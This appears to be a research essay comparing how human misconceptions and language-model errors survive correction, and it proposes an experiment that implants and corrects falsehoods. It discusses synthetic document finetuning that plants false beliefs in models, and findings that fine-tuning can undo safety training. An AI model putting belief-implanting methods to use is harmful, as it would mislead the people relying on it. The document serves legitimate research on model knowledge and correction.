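Scientific American reports a reply to the first objection. The most accurate students in the 2012 study were especially slow on conflicting statements, although better learning should have made them faster. This reply is weakened by a later result in *Competing Explanations of Competing Explanations* (Shtulman and Legare, 2020), where students who had taken more science and mathematics courses were slightly faster on counterintuitive statements. Biology professors provide better evidence, because they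 can hardly have learned badly that plants are alive, yet even they are slower to classify plants as living than to classify animals as living. But as Shtulman and Young point out, a biologist who studies processes inside cells may think about whether plants are alive no more often than anyone else.

Brain scans have not settled whether people who learn a correct answer lose the old misconception or suppress it. If they suppress it, those who answer correctly should show more activity in brain areas linked to inhibition. Versteeg, Hafkemeijer and colleagues (2020), in *An Understanding of (Mis)Understanders*, scanned 50 students as they watched animations of blood flowing through a narrowed vessel. Blood speeds up in the narrow part, but many people expect it to slow down, as cars do where a road narrows. The 20 students who knew the right answer showed no more activity in these areas than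 the 27 who had the misconception. The researchers excluded the other three, whose answers fitted neither group. The result is only weak evidence against suppression, because the groups were small and some of the 20 may never have had the misconception.

Researchers also disagree about what remains of an old error after correction. Shtulman and Legare compared two explanations for the slow answers. Either words such as "mushroom" and "alive" rarely occur together in print, or mushrooms do not fit an intuitive theory of life. To measure this fit, they asked students to rate whether each thing moves on its own, has goals and senses its surroundings. The ratings accounted for 26% of the variation in response times and 35% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 5% and 10% for how often the words occurred together.

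Word association is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, though the comparison favoured the ratings because they came from the same students as the answers, while the word counts came from a general database of publications. A high rating also may not reflect a theory. A simple rule that moving things are alive, which is close to one of diSessa's p-prims, would predict many of the same delays.

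Shtulman and Harrington take the delay as evidence that old ideas form coherent theories, because it appeared for at least four of the five concepts they tested in each subject, and in scientists, whose knowledge is presumably well connected. But as *Persistence of the "Moving Things Are Alive" Heuristic into Adulthood* explains, accounts that describe knowledge as many small resources also predict that old pieces survive learning, as parts of a larger system. So the timing experiments are better evidence that old ideas survive than that they are coherent.

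An old idea can also survive without being a belief. A biologist who needs an extra moment to agree that a plant is alive does not believe that plants are lifeless. Under the operational definition, the biologist's belief has changed, because the scientific idea predicts what the biologist says and does in nearly every situation. The old idea matters mainly if something can bring it back. Shtulman and Legare describe studies in which people with Alzheimer's disease defined life by motion, as young children do, and judged the wind and the sun to be alive.

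### What replacement and suppression predict for a model

Response times are of little use for language models, because a model does about the same amount of computation for each token whether or not the question involves a conflict. Three other tests could serve the same purpose.

| Test after a successful correction | If the truth replaced the error | If the error is suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Contexts unlike the corrective training | The right answer carries over | The old error returns in some of them |
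| Internal activity while the model answers correctly | The old answer is no more active than other wrong answers | Middle layers still favour the old answer, and later layers lower its probability |
| Later training on other material | The correction fades no faster than other knowledge | The old error returns after a little training |

The first test cannot distinguish suppression from an incomplete correction. If an error came from several fragments, the training may have changed one of them and missed the rest. The model would then show surface compliance, giving the corrected answer where it was trained but still making the old error in other contexts, even though nothing was suppressing the error. The second test can help because if the training changed a fragment rather than suppressing it, no sign of the old answer should remain in the contexts where the correction works.

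The third test resembles the studies of people with Alzheimer's disease. Later training can damage what a model learned most recently. If the correction only suppressed the old error, damage to the correction should make the error reappear.

### Two early studies of what training leaves behind

The idea that fine-tuning suppresses what a model has learned rather than removing it comes in large part from two studies of small models, neither of which examined factual misconceptions.

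Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, used artificial tasks with explicit rules, which made it easier to identify what a model could do before and after training. Fine-tuning rarely changed the model's underlying abilities. It usually added a minimal change on top of them, which they call a "wrapper", and this could make an ability seem to have disappeared. When they trained the model further on a task where the old ability was useful, the model started using it again after only a few training updates. They warn that developers could accidentally remove safety training this way while fine-tuning a model for another purpose.

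*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied toxic language, which it describes as a more realistic case than artificial tasks. It examined direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely. The trained model produced less toxic text, but the parts of the network that had promoted such text were still there. The model had learned to bypass them, and the researchers could reverse the effect.

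These results make suppression a serious possibility for factual errors, but facts may behave differently. A model can keep the ability to write insults without contradicting anything else it has learned. A false claim about cattle conflicts with true claims about their eyesight, so knowledge the model already has may support a correction. Even after a perfect correction, though, a model needs some record of popular falsehoods to answer questions about what people used to believe and to write characters who are wrong.

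### Teaching facts after pretraining

Factuality training is post-training that aims to make a model's answers more accurate. Some of it teaches new facts, but according to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), much of it encourages the model to produce more of what it learned in pretraining. The second approach could work well for a model that learned the correct answer but gives a wrong one, though it would do little for a model that never learned the correct answer.

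Adding facts by fine-tuning is difficult. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) trained a model on sets of questions and answers, varying the share of answers that were new to it. The model learned the new facts much more slowly than facts that agreed with what it already knew. As it learned them, its errors on other questions increased in proportion to the amount of new knowledge learned. *Gradual Learning* (2024) reviews similar findings. One is that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model the style of its examples. Another is that training only on facts a model was already likely to get right improved its accuracy more than training on all the facts.

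This difference in speed could help diagnose an error. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, makes a stable error about Rosa Parks. If a model like this has also learned about Claudette Colvin's earlier refusal to give up a bus seat, it should learn the correction faster than a model that has never learned about Colvin, because it already stores the correct answer. Fast learning would therefore be a reason to suspect that training had changed only which of two stored answers the model gives.

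Correcting a model can also change its answers to unrelated questions. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* describes a 2025 finding that teaching a model new facts made it more likely to use the words of the new answers, even in irrelevant contexts. After learning about Colvin, a model might start naming her in answers about other activists. The same paper describes another explanation for the extra errors, which is that a fine-tuned model answers unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers it learned for unfamiliar questions in training. If those answers were confident and specific, the model will guess confidently.

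The best models now do far better on TruthfulQA than GPT-3 did, but accuracy scores do not show whether training removed an error or suppressed it, since either would raise the score. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* notes that most earlier studies of new knowledge and hallucination tested models on questions they had to answer from memory. Such tests can detect damage to other facts, but they do not track whether a particular corrected error reappears in practical tasks or after later training. The best evidence on whether a change reaches related questions still comes from knowledge editing, where edits often changed the target fact but not the model's answers about its consequences.

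### The case that broad training changes more than answers

Pretraining and fine-tuning adjust the same weights by the same basic method. They differ mainly in the amount and variety of training data, so there is no fixed point at which training begins to change a model's knowledge rather than only its answers. A model trained on a narrow set of corrections may learn only a wrapper, a small change that suppresses the old error without removing it, because that is enough to fit the examples.

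Synthetic document finetuning supports this argument, because training a model on varied documents that state a false claim affects far more than its answers to direct questions about that claim. Such documents should be able to spread a correction at least as far, since the correction also fits the rest of what the model knows. The algebra experiment also supports the argument, because training on ten errors at once improved the models' correct solutions.

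But training can spread a claim widely without erasing the claim it contradicts, as when Newton's law remained available to the model trained on a false law of gravity. If corrections work the same way, a broadly corrected model could give the right answer in nearly every context and still contain the old error.

### Correcting an error that the model picked up by itself

The main gap in the evidence is that researchers have mostly implanted falsehoods over facts that a model had already learned. Correcting an error from pretraining is a different experiment, and it could remove the old answer more or less thoroughly than implanting a falsehood does.

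An implanted falsehood contradicts much of what the model has learned, which may make it easy to remove. A natural error may fit well with other popular ideas and appear in many thousands of documents throughout pretraining, so it could be harder to remove than anything researchers add afterwards. But if the error is a common myth, the pretraining data probably also includes refutations of it, and correcting the error might only require making those refutations more influential.

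A direct comparison would need a model whose developers have published its training text, so that researchers could check how often each falsehood and its refutation appear. The study could proceed as follows:

1. Ask the model about several hundred common misconceptions, each in 20 wordings and separate conversations. Keep 200 on which it gives the same wrong answer at least 80% of the time, and record whether it also accepts false consequences of each error.
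2. In a copy of the model, implant 200 equally plausible falsehoods over facts it knows, until it states them as consistently as the natural errors.
3. Choose half of the errors in each group at random and correct them, using the same amount of text for each. Compare short questions and answers with varied documents that explain why the false idea fails. The uncorrected half shows what changes without a correction, as the second subject did in Shtulman and Young's experiment.
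4. Test the corrections in new wordings, other languages and practical tasks, and on consequences that no training document mentioned.
5. Before the correction, train a probe to detect when the model is about to give the old answer. Apply it again afterwards, while the model is answering correctly.
6. Train the corrected models further, some on unrelated material such as recipes and some on the kinds of text where the errors are common, with the false claims themselves removed. Repeat the tests at intervals.

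The last step uses two kinds of text because Jain and colleagues saw abilities return when the new task made them useful. Stories about bullfighting might bring back a suppressed idea about bulls even if recipes don't.

The researchers could measure how much of an error returns as

return = (e₃ − e₂) / (e₁ − e₂)

where e₁ is the share of answers that contain the old error before the correction, e₂ is the share just after it, and e₃ is the share after the further training. Suppose the error appears in 90% of answers at first, 5% after the correction and 39% after the further training. The return is then 34/85, or 40%. Some of this could be ordinary forgetting. If the same training raises the rate of popular wrong answers from 5% to 14% on facts that the model always knew, forgetting could explain 9 of the 34 points. The remaining 25 points would still be a return of about 29%.

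Correction might leave traces of the old error that don't show up in any answer. Researchers could look for them by training a corrected model on the old falsehood and counting the steps it needs to relearn it. If it needs 40 steps, but 200 for an equally plausible falsehood that never appeared in its answers, some of the old error probably survived. Researchers would have to match the two falsehoods carefully for plausibility, because Slocum and colleagues found that a claim's initial plausibility strongly predicted how well they could implant it.

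Half of the corrective documents should refute the myth that red provokes bulls, and the other half should explain what does provoke them without mentioning the myth. Refuting a myth also repeats it, which could strengthen the model's association between "bull" and "red" even as the model learns that the claim is false. If the documents that omit the myth work as well in new contexts and the old error returns less, developers would have a reason to prefer them.

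The records from the first step would show whether errors whose consequences the model accepts are harder to remove than isolated ones, as Chi's ranking of students' errors predicts. Even if training removed the false sentence, a connected error might return because the ideas around it still imply it. If it did, the researchers could correct those ideas too and check whether the error stops returning.
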